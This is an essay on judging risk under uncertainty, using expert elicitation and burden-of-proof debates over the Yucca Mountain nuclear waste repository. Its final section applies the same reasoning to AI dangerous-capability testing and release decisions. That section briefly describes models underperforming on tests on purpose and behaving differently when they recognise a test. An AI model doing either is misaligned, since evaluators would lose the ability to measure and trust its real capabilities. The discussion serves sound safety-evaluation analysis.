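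When few eruptions have occurred, their rate is uncertain even if everyone agrees on the count. If eruptions happen at random and at a constant rate, three in a million years give a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 7.8 per million years for the true rate, and eight give a range of 4 to 14.

The experts then had to judge where the next volcano would form. Some drew a zone around the existing volcanoes and treated every place inside it as equally likely. Others assumed that the chance fell off gradually with distance from past eruptions. The repository would have been close to the existing volcanoes but not among them, so each expert's estimate of the risk to it depended heavily on where the zone ended or how quickly the chance fell off.

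Magma could reach the waste even if a volcano did not form directly above it. It rises through long, thin cracks and hardens into sheets called dikes, which can extend for kilometers. The experts therefore also gave probabilities for the length and direction of a dike. They did the same for the number of past eruptions that geologists had missed.

Few of the ten experts chose a single answer to each question. An expert might give 70 percent of the weight to one map of future eruptions and 30 percent to another. Geomatrix calculated the results for every combination of answers, which gave a range of estimates for each expert, and then averaged the experts' results with equal weights.

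The mean estimate was about 15 chances in a billion per year that magma would reach the repository, or about 1 in 6,700 over 10,000 years. An expert who expected five eruptions per million years and gave each a 0.3 percent chance of reaching the waste would arrive at the same figure. The 90 percent range ran from 0.54 to 49 in a billion, a factor of about 90. The 1992 evaluation's figures came to about 6 in a billion, well inside that range.

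DOE began an update in 2004, after magnetic surveys from aircraft found possible buried volcanoes in the area. Eight experts, most of them from the first panel, finished it in 2008. Their mean estimate was about 31 in a billion, twice the earlier mean but still within the earlier range.

Geomatrix presented its probabilities as expert judgments rather than measurements. It named the experts, described how each had reasoned and published the range along with the mean. The study's main weakness was that all ten experts relied on the same few volcanoes and much the same theories. In 2005, some Nevada geologists argued that the volcanoes near the site belong to a much longer belt, from Death Valley to central Nevada, and that parts of this belt have been more active. If they are right, most of the panel could have been wrong in the same direction, and adding experts with the same training would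 not have helped.

### What an average can hide

The exact mean mattered because federal rules let DOE omit from its calculations any event with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of happening over 10,000 years, or 10 in a billion per year. The mean was 15 in a billion per year, so DOE had to include an eruption.

Here are two imaginary panels of ten experts, with estimates in chances per billion per year:

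| | Panel that agrees | Panel that disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Individual estimates | All ten say 10.9 | Nine say 1 and one says 100 |
| Mean | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Median | 10.9 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 10.9 | 1.6 |

The panels' means are identical, although nobody on the second panel believes the chance is anywhere near 10.9. One expert's estimate accounts for more than 90 percent of that panel's mean. DOE would have to plan for an eruption if it used the mean, but could ignore eruptions if it used the median or the geometric mean (which averages the estimates by multiplying rather than adding).

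If each expert is equally likely to be correct, the ordinary mean of their estimates is the right choice under the rules of probability. The mean also protects the public by giving weight to a lone dissenter who may turn out to be right. But it describes the panel's views poorly, and readers need the individual estimates to see whether the experts agree.

In the real study, Geomatrix found that most of the uncertainty came from each expert's doubts about his own models rather than from disagreement among the experts. Reporting only the mean would have hidden both kinds of uncertainty.

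### The Academy's million-year claim

In 1992 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to advise the Environmental Protection Agency on a radiation standard for Yucca Mountain. A committee of 15, chaired by Robert Fri, the president of the research institute Resources for the Future, published its report in 1995. The committee recommended checking the repository's safety at the time of greatest risk, even if that was hundreds of thousands of years away, instead of stopping at 10,000 years.

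This would make sense only if somebody could estimate the risk that far ahead. The committee believed geologists could, and concluded that the probabilities and effects of climate change, earthquakes and eruptions were "sufficiently boundable" to include in assessments covering about a million years.

The recommendations would also have put more weight on a single estimate of overall risk. John Cantlon, chairman of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, noted at its *1995 Fall Board Meeting* (1995) that the committee had played down the NRC's separate requirements for the parts of a repository. Because DOE also had to meet those requirements, such as a minimum lifetime for the waste containers, an error in the overall estimate mattered less.

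Shrader-Frechette criticized the million-year claim in the journal *BioScience* in 1996. She praised the committee for considering future generations and for letting the public decide what level of risk is acceptable, but called its confidence in long-range geology an example of "controversial and subjective opinions posing as scientific conclusions." The 1992 reviewers had warned that nobody could quantify such predictions with standard statistics. The committee did not explain why it disagreed with them or list their report in its bibliography.

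However, the two groups may not have disagreed, because a geologist can put a bound on a risk without estimating it exactly. The top of the range in the volcanic study is 49 in a billion per year. If that rate stayed constant, magma would have a 4.8 percent chance of reaching the repository in a million years. Someone who accepts the range can therefore be fairly confident that the risk over that period is below 5 percent, even without being able to predict eruptions. The range still bounds the risk even though, as Shrader-Frechette would point out, it consists largely of expert opinion.

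In 1997 Shrader-Frechette accepted that the committee's two positions might be consistent, but said that it should have discussed the matter. She also asked how the committee could be so confident about geology while admitting serious uncertainty about flow through cracks and expecting several ice ages in the next million years. Her objection is a good one where water is concerned, but it is weaker against the volcano estimates, which do not depend on the climate in any obvious way.

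The committee states that nobody can predict human behavior in the distant future. She also argues that if people can affect how the repository performs, nobody can predict its performance either. Whether this argument holds again depends on the hazard, since people might pump out groundwater or change the climate but are unlikely to cause an eruption.

Fri's reply, *Guessing Is Not the Point*, appeared on the page after her *BioScience* article. He had already explained the basis of the million-year claim in a June 1995 article for the magazine *Resources*. He called it a question of science, not policy, but wrote that the committee's answer rested on expert judgment that the basic geology would remain fairly stable, "not on the testable hypotheses of scientific method," and that other experts might reach a different conclusion.

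Fri thus conceded most of what Shrader-Frechette wanted. They agreed that the claim was an expert judgment that nobody could test, but disagreed over whether such a judgment counts as science. That disagreement matters less than whether the report's readers knew they were being given an expert judgment, and on that point she had some reason to complain. Fri made his admission in a magazine article, where he said the views were his own.

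The committee was more careful about human intrusion. It found no scientific basis for estimating how often people would drill into the repository, so it gave no probability. It recommended leaving intrusion out of the risk calculation and testing separately how well the repository would withstand an assumed intrusion. This is more honest than inventing a number, but the resulting "total" risk leaves out one of the hazards, and anyone who quotes it should mention the omission.

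Shrader-Frechette also opposed the committee's advice to limit people's risk of death rather than the dose of radiation they receive. Fri argued that a limit on risk would not have to change each time scientists found radiation to be more harmful than they had thought, as they repeatedly had. She replied that people can measure a dose but have to calculate a risk, which leaves more room for manipulation. She preferred to have both limits, as the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends. Her reply is good for people who are already receiving a dose, but DOE would have to calculate both the dose and the risk for people who will live 300,000 years from now.

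### Are experts overconfident?

Forecasters are *well calibrated* if events to which they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Their 90 percent ranges should contain the true value about nine times in ten. If the ranges contain it much less often, the forecasters are overconfident.

Shrader-Frechette cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky for the finding that experts who go beyond their data make many of the same errors as other people. Her main example from the nuclear industry is the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), in which a team working for the NRC estimated the chances of accidents at American reactors.

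Early in her book, she writes that *all* the accident frequencies from operating experience fell outside the study's 90 percent ranges. Later she explains that Dutch researchers compared the study with Oak Ridge National Laboratory data on failures of seven reactor subsystems, such as emergency cooling, and that all seven values fell outside those ranges. Only the later account is believable, because far too few serious accidents had occurred to calculate a frequency for each kind.

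If the ranges had been well calibrated and the errors independent, the chance of all seven ranges missing the true value would have been 0.1⁷, or 1 in 10 million. The errors were probably not independent, since the same team used the same methods throughout, and one bad assumption could have spoiled several estimates. The misses are therefore strong evidence that this study's ranges were too narrow, but weaker evidence about experts in general.

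The operating data were also open to interpretation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* includes a comparison, based on a 1982 NRC report, of two analyses of a past fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The NRC put the risk from the fire about 100 times higher than the industry did.

Other reviewers had reached a similar view of the study before Shrader-Frechette. In 1978 an NRC-appointed group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study's error ranges were "greatly understated." Lellouche, in *WASH-1400* (1981), disagreed in part. He reported that the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute had found the ranges perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much. According to a follow-up letter, *Further Information on "WASH-1400"* (1981), the original analysis could put the uncertainty at no more than a factor of 3.88, on the assumption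 that the statistical bounds from experience up to 1980 would always hold.

This defense concerned core melts, not the seven subsystems, and reactors had not run long enough to test the core-melt estimate well. The study had estimated about one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By 1981 American reactors had run for roughly 500 years in total. Even if melts were ten times as common as the study estimated, the chance of having none in that time would have been 78 percent. In fact, part of the core at Three Mile Island had melted in 1979, although engineers did not learn how much until years later. Subsystems fail far more often than cores melt, so their failures are a much better test of whether the team knew how uncertain its estimates were.

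Some experts are well calibrated. When American weather forecasters give a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. They make the same kind of forecast every day and find out the next day whether it rained, feedback that the specialists on the volcanic panel will never get.

One remedy is to use a field's past errors to correct its experts' current estimates. *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* does this for physics measurements and for projections of population and energy use. For example, if a field's 90 percent ranges have contained the true value only 60 percent of the time, and the errors follow a bell curve, its experts should make their ranges about twice as wide. The correction works only in fields where someone has checked past estimates against the true values.

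### The case for using experts' probabilities anyway

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can accept all this evidence and still defend the use of expert opinion. Someone has to decide what to do about the waste, and leaving out a hazard because nobody has measured it amounts to giving it a probability of zero. The engineer with the two pumps would make this mistake if she reported 0.04 percent, the figure that ignores a shared defect. The estimate of 0.24 percent includes a guess but is probably closer to the truth.

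Subjective probabilities are not arbitrary, because a person's probabilities have to be consistent with one another and change in the right way when new evidence comes in. Two experts who disagree about how likely an eruption is can be asked for their reasons, and both may change their minds after learning the age of a lava flow. Geologists had long disputed the age of the youngest volcano near Yucca Mountain, for example, and later measurements put it at about 77,000 years.

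This defense works only if other people can see what the experts did. In 1996, NRC staff set out a nine-step procedure for elicitation that included careful selection of the experts, training in how to express uncertainty, a chance to revise their answers and a written record of their reasoning. From 1990 to 1999, the European Commission and the NRC jointly studied the computer programs that estimate the consequences of nuclear accidents, and the European Commission afterward published a guide to expert elicitation.

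Analysts can also test the experts with the "classical model," a method developed by Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens 2008) reviews 17 years of studies that used it. Along with the questions they want answered, analysts ask "seed" questions from the same field, to which they know the answers and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, and should believe there is a 90 percent chance that the true value lies between the low and high ones.

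On 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about two true answers outside these ranges. If another expert had 11, the analysts would give that expert's opinions little or no weight in the final average, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in a million tries. The analysts also reward narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ones.

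Geomatrix did not score its experts in this way and gave all ten the same weight. It could have shown them part of the record from another volcanic field, asked them to estimate the rest and checked their answers. This test could not have proved them right about Yucca Mountain, since an expert can understand a well-studied field and still misjudge an unfamiliar one. But poor scores would have been a useful warning, and no other check was available because nobody will live long enough to test the estimates directly.

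NRC staff added that elicitation should not replace reasonably obtainable data, which is also Shrader-Frechette's most practical complaint. DOE met this requirement in the volcanic update by drilling into several of the possible buried volcanoes before the second panel gave its final opinions, to find out what they were and when they had erupted.

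## How much proof a permanent decision needs, and who must supply it

Even a good panel of experts can give only a probability. Somebody then has to decide whether, say, a 90 percent chance that Yucca Mountain will contain the waste is high enough. That depends on what they are deciding and how bad a mistake would be.

### False alarms and missed hazards

Evaluators can make two kinds of mistake about a site. In a *false positive*, they report a hazard that does not exist, and the country may abandon a good site. In a *false negative*, they miss a real hazard, and the country may bury its waste in a site that leaks.

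Evaluators can mistakenly approve a bad site or reject a good one, and with the same evidence they can usually reduce the risk of one mistake only by increasing the risk of the other. If they reject sites at the first sign of trouble, they will approve few bad ones but reject many good ones. To reduce both risks, they need better evidence.

Shrader-Frechette uses the statistical terms type I error, which is rejecting a true *null hypothesis* (the claim under test), and type II error, which is failing to reject a false one. Her example of a null hypothesis is that only one ten-millionth of the allowable releases from Yucca Mountain will reach the water table over 100,000 years. She treats wrongly rejecting it as giving up a safe repository, and wrongly keeping it as using an unsafe one. But the hypothesis could be false and the site still safe, because a repository could release a thousand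 times as much and remain far within the legal limit. Her argument is easier to follow in terms of false alarms and missed hazards.

She says that pure scientists usually worry more about false alarms, because they would rather overlook a truth than accept a falsehood. She argues that a government deciding on a repository should worry more about missed hazards, because preventing harm is more important than providing a benefit, and because the public has less money and information to protect itself than the industry does. Nobody can compensate a person for being killed, so it is wrong to impose a significant risk of death without consent, and people not yet born cannot consent. They would also bear most of the risk, although earlier generations used most of the electricity.

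Her position is a version of the argument from *inductive risk*. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that people demand much better evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

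Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. This is good advice, but the Core Team did not follow it in 1992. Its members voted on findings without giving probabilities and could not answer "not yet known," so each had to decide privately how much evidence was enough.

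### The same probability, two decisions

Suppose a site has a probability *p* of being sound. A decision about it brings a gain *G* if the site is sound and a loss *L* if it is not. On average, the decision does more good than harm if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The gains and losses below are invented, in arbitrary units:

| Decision | Gain if the site is sound | Loss if it is not | Probability needed |
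|---|---|---|---|
| Study the site further | 10 | 5 | 33 percent |
| Close the repository for good | 10 | 1,000 | 99 percent |

If the evaluators put the probability at 90 percent, further study gains 8.5 units on average and permanent closure loses 91. They can therefore support more study and oppose closure without changing their estimate.

The required probability depends heavily on how bad a failure would be. If the loss from closing a bad site were 50 units instead of 1,000, a probability of 83 percent would be enough, and the same evaluators could support closure. Shrader-Frechette's evidence does not support her claim that a repository catastrophe could presumably wipe out an entire culture.

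She cites an extrapolation by government researchers that each existing waste site could cause about 12 cancers and 116 genetic deaths per century. She says the cancer deaths alone could be in the hundreds of thousands per site over 10,000 years. But 10,000 years is 100 centuries, so the figures she cites give about 1,200 cancers and 11,600 genetic deaths per site, which would be a terrible toll but would not end a culture.

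The calculations Macfarlane described also suggest a smaller disaster. The peak dose of 800 millirem a year would be more than 50 times the legal limit of 15, but only about two and a half times what the average American receives from natural sources. It would harm some people living nearby, most likely by giving them cancer. The models may be wrong, and a cautious evaluator would allow for something worse.

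Shrader-Frechette also borrows an argument from the political philosopher Brian Barry. We would call a person crazy for taking a possibly fatal step on the ground that it was too early to rule it out. Barry thinks the same reasoning applies with even more force to a choice that endangers millions of people over many centuries. The argument is persuasive if there is a safe alternative, such as not taking the step. But the waste already exists, so the country cannot avoid the risk by doing nothing.

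### Who has to prove it

The *standard of proof* is how much evidence is enough, and the *burden of proof* determines who loses if there isn't enough. DOE's lower-level findings put the burden on the site's opponents, because a site passed unless the evidence showed it was unlikely to qualify.

Shrader-Frechette makes two conflicting proposals for changing this. In her chapter on faulty inferences, she says it is unfair to put the burden of proof on one side of a controversy. She suggests that decisions about Yucca Mountain should follow the rule in civil cases and favor the side with the greater weight of evidence. But in her last chapter, she says that when a technology's effects are uncertain, the burden belongs on those who benefit from it, not on its potential victims.

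She makes the second proposal because victims often bear the costs even when they have done nothing wrong. She cites a federal insurance study of the Three Mile Island accident. The study considered a more severe accident that would have forced people to evacuate. An average family in nearby Harrisburg would have lost $67,000, even with no medical costs, and could have recovered only $2,247.

The civil rule is also less neutral than Shrader-Frechette suggests. A plaintiff wins by showing that a claim is more likely true than not, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In a suit over a toxic leak, the alleged victims are the plaintiffs, so they bear the burden of proof, which she herself wants to change.

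If officials weighed both sides equally, they could close a repository that was only 51 percent likely to be sound. That would make sense if a false alarm and a missed hazard were equally harmful, but she argues over several pages that they are not. The second proposal therefore fits better with the rest of her book and is the better rule for permanent closure. Equal weighing would be strict enough, and perhaps too strict, for a decision to continue studying a site.

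### Reasonable expectation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing rules put the burden of proof on DOE, which had to demonstrate that the repository would comply with the safety limits. Under the *reasonable expectation* standard in 10 CFR Part 63, the Commission must be "satisfied that compliance will be achieved based upon the full record before it." The standard requires less than absolute proof, because nobody can prove how a repository will perform in the distant future, and it allows for the greater uncertainty of long-term predictions.

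The rule also forbids DOE to leave out something important just because it is hard to quantify. This answers one of Shrader-Frechette's best objections to the 1992 evaluation, which relied on studies that did not measure the danger from faulting or human intrusion.

Another part of the rule, which she would probably like less, requires DOE to consider the full range of reasonable values for each quantity in its models, not only the extreme ones. A worst-case analysis guards better against missed hazards, but if an analyst chooses the worst value for every quantity, the combined result may be so unlikely that the Commission learns little from it. According to the text of the regulation on FindLaw, the Commission may also use qualitative judgment, for example about whether the repository's barriers are different enough that one would still work if another failed.

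The definition includes no probability, so two commissioners could read the same record, agree on every calculation and still disagree about whether they are "satisfied." The rule offsets some of this vagueness by specifying what DOE has to show. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository* (2001), which created Part 63, set the limit at 15 millirem a year for a hypothetical adult who lives near the site and drinks two liters of well water a day. DOE had to assume that the radioactive material was mixed into 3,000 acre-feet of water, roughly enough for 15 to 25 farms, and that human biology would not change.

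Nobody can predict who will live near Yucca Mountain in 9,000 years or whether they will drink from wells, so the rule uses an assumption instead. DOE can then calculate whether the repository passes, but even if it does, the calculated dose does not predict what anyone will receive.

The 2001 rule, Part 63, also removed one safeguard, the separate numerical limits for parts of the repository. It still requires both natural and engineered barriers, but compliance depends mainly on the total dose, so DOE has less protection against an error in the overall calculation.

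At first, the dose limit applied for only 10,000 years. DOE had to estimate the highest dose after that for its environmental impact statement, but the repository did not have to keep that dose below any limit. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected the cutoff because it conflicted with the 1995 Academy report. The government then extended the rule to one million years, with a limit of 100 millirem a year after the first 10,000 years.

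### What the staff found, and what was missing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff had been reviewing the Department of Energy's (DOE) 2008 application for more than a year when DOE asked to withdraw it in March 2010. A licensing board refused the request. The commissioners split evenly over whether to overrule the board, and the money ran out. In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume work. The staff published most of the five-volume *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* between October 2014 and January 2015.

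Power Magazine's *NRC Deems Nuclear Waste Storage at Yucca Mountain Safe* noted that the October 2014 volume covers safety after closure, for a period ending one million years after disposal. Its subjects include corrosion, water seepage, volcanic disruption and DOE's use of expert elicitation. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff found "with reasonable expectation" that DOE had demonstrated compliance. In their view, the repository had multiple barriers and met the limits for individual doses, human intrusion and groundwater.

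The staff nevertheless recommended in January 2015 that the Commission not authorize construction. DOE did not own or control the land for the repository's operations area and lacked certain water rights. NNBW's *Land, water rights needed for Nevada nuclear dump* reported that Nevada had refused for years to provide water to the site. A required supplement to the environmental impact statement was also unfinished.

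None of these gaps concerned the geology, so the evaluation is substantial evidence against the claim that nobody could make a respectable case for the site. It is weak evidence about whether DOE had reasoned well in 1992, because by 2008 DOE had 16 more years of data and a different container.

The staff's finding is also not enough under the rule, which requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself to be satisfied on the full record. When the October volume came out, the Commission explained that a licensing decision would also require hearings on the objections to the application. Those hearings never finished, so the record was incomplete. The staff had checked DOE's case, but opponents had not yet had a full chance to find mistakes in it.

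### A century above ground

Shrader-Frechette's alternative is to store the waste on the surface for about a century, which she calls *negotiated, monitored, retrievable storage*. Several regional facilities would hold the waste, with legal limits on how much each could take and for how long. A "public defender for the future," with an independent technical staff, could challenge policies that were unfair to later generations. The beneficiaries of nuclear power would pay into a trust to cover future harm. After the century of storage, the country would decide whether to bury the waste or keep storing it.

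Waiting has some technical advantages. She cites the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, who favored eventual burial but wanted to let the waste cool first. He estimated that waste cooled for 100 years would give off a quarter as much heat as waste cooled for ten. Cooler waste is less likely to crack the rock around it, and DOE could pack it more tightly.

Storage has less of a cost advantage than she suggests. By her figures, building one facility and running it for a century would cost about $8 billion. Storing the 87,000 tons of spent fuel that she expected American reactors to produce would take six large facilities and cost about $48 billion. She puts the cost of a permanent repository at $40 billion to $51 billion. A century of storage would therefore cost about as much as a repository, and the country would still have to pay for a repository or more storage afterward.

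### Does the criticism prove too much?

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also rule out something its author accepts. Storage for a century also needs a forecast, but of institutions instead of rock. Every year, somebody has to inspect the casks, replace the ones that wear out, keep thieves away and pay for it all.

Shrader-Frechette's own book gives reasons to doubt this forecast. She reports warnings by the Environmental Protection Agency that the country cannot count on institutional safeguards for more than a century, and her plan would need them for that entire time. She also reports that more than 500,000 gallons of waste leaked into the soil at Hanford, in Washington State, where workers were supposed to be watching it. She accuses DOE's managers of repeatedly putting production schedules ahead of safety, and such managers might neglect a storage site as easily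 as they could misjudge a repository.

She even uses ancient Egypt on both sides of the argument. On the book's first page, she warns how badly people protect things by noting that robbers looted some of the pharaohs' tombs within centuries. Near the end, she cites the pyramids as evidence that engineers can build highly protective structures above ground.

A century is also long enough for a country to change completely. A storage site that opened in eastern Germany in 1890 would, by 1990, have belonged to an empire, a republic, the Nazi state and a communist state, and gone through two world wars.

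The engineer David Okrent raised a similar objection to her comments on the 1995 Academy report. In *Pigford, Shrader-Frechette & the NRC Report on Yucca Mountain* (1998), he noted that she supported judging the repository at the time of greatest risk, even if that was hundreds of thousands of years away, but doubted that anyone could make reliable predictions so far ahead. He asked whether this meant geologic disposal could never solve the problem.

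Okrent also compared nuclear waste with chemical waste. Arsenic, chromium and nickel never decay, yet regulators usually plan for only about 100 years when they approve a dump for them. He wrote that some real chemical waste sites could eventually expose people living nearby to a risk of cancer approaching certainty. For nuclear waste, the original 1985 federal standard was meant to keep early deaths below 1,000 worldwide over 10,000 years, or about one every ten years. Money spent meeting such a strict standard is not available to help people alive now.

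The comparison shows that the United States treats similar dangers very differently, but not which treatment is wrong, since regulators may be far too careless about arsenic.

### Inspection and repair

Shrader-Frechette replies that people can inspect stored waste and correct their mistakes. Inspectors could spot a corroding cask and replace it before it leaked. People would also be less likely to drill into a building by accident than into an unmarked tunnel. Her plan still needs a forecast, but for 100 years instead of 10,000.

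This is a good reply, as the earlier formula shows. Suppose a mistake causes a loss of 50 units if somebody catches it in time and 1,000 units if nobody does. If inspectors catch 99 percent of failures, the average loss from a wrong decision is 59.5 units, and the required probability is only 86 percent. If they catch 10 percent, the average loss is 905 units, and the required probability is 98.9 percent, almost as high as for a decision that nobody can reverse. A closed repository is near the irreversible end of this scale.

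However, DOE could still have reversed its decision after the repository opened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a repository in stages, and DOE must be able to remove the waste until permanent closure. Shrader-Frechette says in one chapter that the waste would be retrievable for only the first 50 years, but in the next she says that the rules require at least 110 years. She concludes from the longer period that officials have already accepted a century of retrievable storage as safe. This does not follow, because waste in a tunnel faces different dangers from waste in a building.

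If the period is 110 years, her plan and DOE's are more alike than they seem, since both would let people change their minds for about a century. They differ mainly in which problems people would be likely to notice. A cask in a building is exposed to weather, accidents and neglect, and most of the resulting damage would be visible. A nickel-alloy container underground should hardly corrode in a century, even if it will fail after 3,000 years, so monitoring it would reveal few of the failures that matter most. Monitoring would be more useful for finding unexpected problems, such as fast-flowing water in the tunnels.

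For the same reason, waiting a century would answer only some of the critics' questions. It would allow corrosion tests 20 times as long as the five-year ones at Livermore, and perhaps better containers. But geologists would learn almost nothing new about volcanoes, because another 100 years without an eruption would add very little to a million-year record.

### Who inherits the decision

Delaying burial also harms later generations. Most of the people guarding the waste in the 2090s would have been born long after the reactors that produced it shut down. They would have to pay for new casks, run the same risks of theft and accident, and then make the decision their great-grandparents had put off. Supporters of burial argue that the generations who used the electricity should dispose of the waste.

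Shrader-Frechette answers that a leaking repository could be a worse burden, especially if nobody was monitoring it. Storage at least gives later generations a choice, and the trust fund she proposes would help them pay to act on it. But the fund would be another institution that had to survive for a century, and a choice is worth less to people who cannot afford to act on it.

She admits that it is harder to answer the objection that temporary storage would become permanent. The government had proposed surface storage in 1972 and dropped the idea in 1975, after the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the facilities could turn into cheap permanent repositories. She proposes to prevent this with legal deadlines and continued research on burial. If no community will accept a repository, she says, regional storage is the best the country can do.

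Events since 1993 support the objection. A third of the century she proposed has passed, and the waste is still scattered around the country. No community has negotiated a regional facility of the kind she wanted, and no public defender represents future generations. The country has paid heavily for the delay but still lacks most of the safeguards.

Her plan also lacks a rule for when to stop waiting. She grants that nobody can be certain about a repository, and asks only for "more certainty than we have now." People could make the same request in 2093, and again a century later. They could avoid this by deciding in advance what evidence would be enough to close a repository, such as a set number of years of corrosion tests under realistic conditions, and what evidence would make them abandon the site.

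## Releasing an AI model because tests found no dangerous capability

AI developers have tried to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to release a model. Several specify which abilities would make a new model dangerous, then test for them before release. When the testers find none, the developer has to decide how much weight to give that result, as DOE did in 1992.

### Thresholds, safety cases and open weights

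An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training. Developers don't program the model's abilities one by one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it. Engineers know roughly what load a bridge should carry before anyone builds it, but AI developers are more like DOE's geologists, who had to find out what was inside Yucca Mountain.

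A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a developer has promised to treat a model as dangerous. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. Testers cannot safely measure this help directly, so they mostly use harmless substitutes, such as questions about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment.

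Developers publish many of their results in a *system card*, a report on a model and the protections around it. A *safety case* goes further by making a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

How strong the argument needs to be depends on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, add filters or withdraw it. In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can run or modify the model and the developer cannot recall it. This makes the decision more like closing a repository than continuing to study a site.

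### The inability argument and the 1992 rule

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes an *inability argument* as a developer's claim that a model lacks the ability to cause a given harm. A developer whose model has the ability needs a different argument, for instance that safeguards will control it.

Here is the inability argument beside the reasoning that led from the 1992 voting rule to a belief about Yucca Mountain:

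| | AI model | Yucca Mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | If a model scores below a threshold in tests, the developer classifies it as below the threshold | If current information does not indicate that the site fails a condition, the evidence supports a lower-level finding |
| Premise | This model scored below the threshold | Current information does not indicate that the site fails |
| Interim conclusion | The developer classifies the model as below the threshold | The evidence supports a lower-level finding |
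| Premise | A model with this classification lacks the dangerous ability | A site with this finding is likely to meet the condition |
| Interim conclusion | This model lacks the dangerous ability | The site is likely to meet the condition |
| Premise | Nobody can use a model for a harm that it lacks the ability to enable | (None) |
| Conclusion | Releasing the model does not create this danger | (None, because the finding permitted only further study) |

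The first premise is true by definition in both columns. The second premise is better in the AI version because ignorance alone cannot make it true. A developer can report a model's score only if somebody has tested the model.

The fallacy in the 1992 reasoning was in the next premise, and the AI version has the same gap there. Its wording is also stronger: "lacks the ability" rather than "likely to meet the condition." Barrett and colleagues use an example in which the developer claims that a model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards." No set of tests could cover every realistic setting, so the developer has to infer most of that claim from tests in a few.

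The last premise applies only to the harm that the threshold describes. A model that falls just short of the threshold may still give somebody a little help, and it may be able to do other harm for which the developer set no threshold.

Barrett and colleagues allow the argument to include inductive steps if they are credible enough to meet a standard set in advance, but any deductive steps must be valid. They also want evaluators to ask how much the evidence raised a claim's probability. For a clean test result, that increase depends mostly on the detection probability.

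### How testers can miss an ability

To detect a dangerous ability, testers have to test for the right threat. They also have to draw the ability out, and the model has to behave in the test as it would elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80 percent chance that the tests cover the right threat. If they do, there is a 70 percent chance that the testers work hard enough to draw out the ability, and if they do that, a 90 percent chance that the model shows it. The detection probability is

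0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50

By the formula used earlier for Yucca Mountain, finding no dangerous capability would lower the probability of danger only from 10 percent to about 5.2 percent. The detection probability cannot exceed the lowest of the three numbers, so a developer that puts all its effort into raising one of them will soon learn little more.

A model's test score can be lower than its ability, sometimes because the model did not try. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and distinguish it from a *propensity*, which is what the model tends to do. A model may know how to make a weapon but refuse to explain it. It may also fail a task because the testers gave it no web browser, worded the instructions badly or allowed too few attempts.

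Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. If the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, testers may learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. Police officers who measured traffic speeds only from marked cars would have the same problem, since drivers slow down when they see one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mention evaluation awareness as one reason a model's behavior in one situation may not carry over to another.

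### Claude Opus 4 and a verdict of "not yet determined"

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. The protections, which it calls the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, are meant to keep people from using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to prevent the theft of its weights.

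Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model was dangerous enough to need the stronger protections. Its policy requires them if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one.

This is the separate verdict that Shrader-Frechette wanted DOE's evaluators to have. The 1992 rule grouped unknown cases with likely passes, whereas Anthropic's policy groups them with failures. The words "sufficiently far" also add a margin, so a model that scores just below a threshold doesn't automatically pass.

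Secondhand accounts can easily blur the difference between "not determined" and "not dangerous." TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that the model "hasn't technically passed" the threshold, which sounds like a test result. The article also said that Anthropic could not rule out the possibility.

Anthropic could accept this verdict because it had an option between releasing the model normally and withholding it: releasing it with extra protections. It added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. It also offered rewards to people who found ways around the protections, and limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights. If later tests showed that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic could relax the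 protections. Excessive caution would mean only some extra computing and some harmless requests blocked by mistake.

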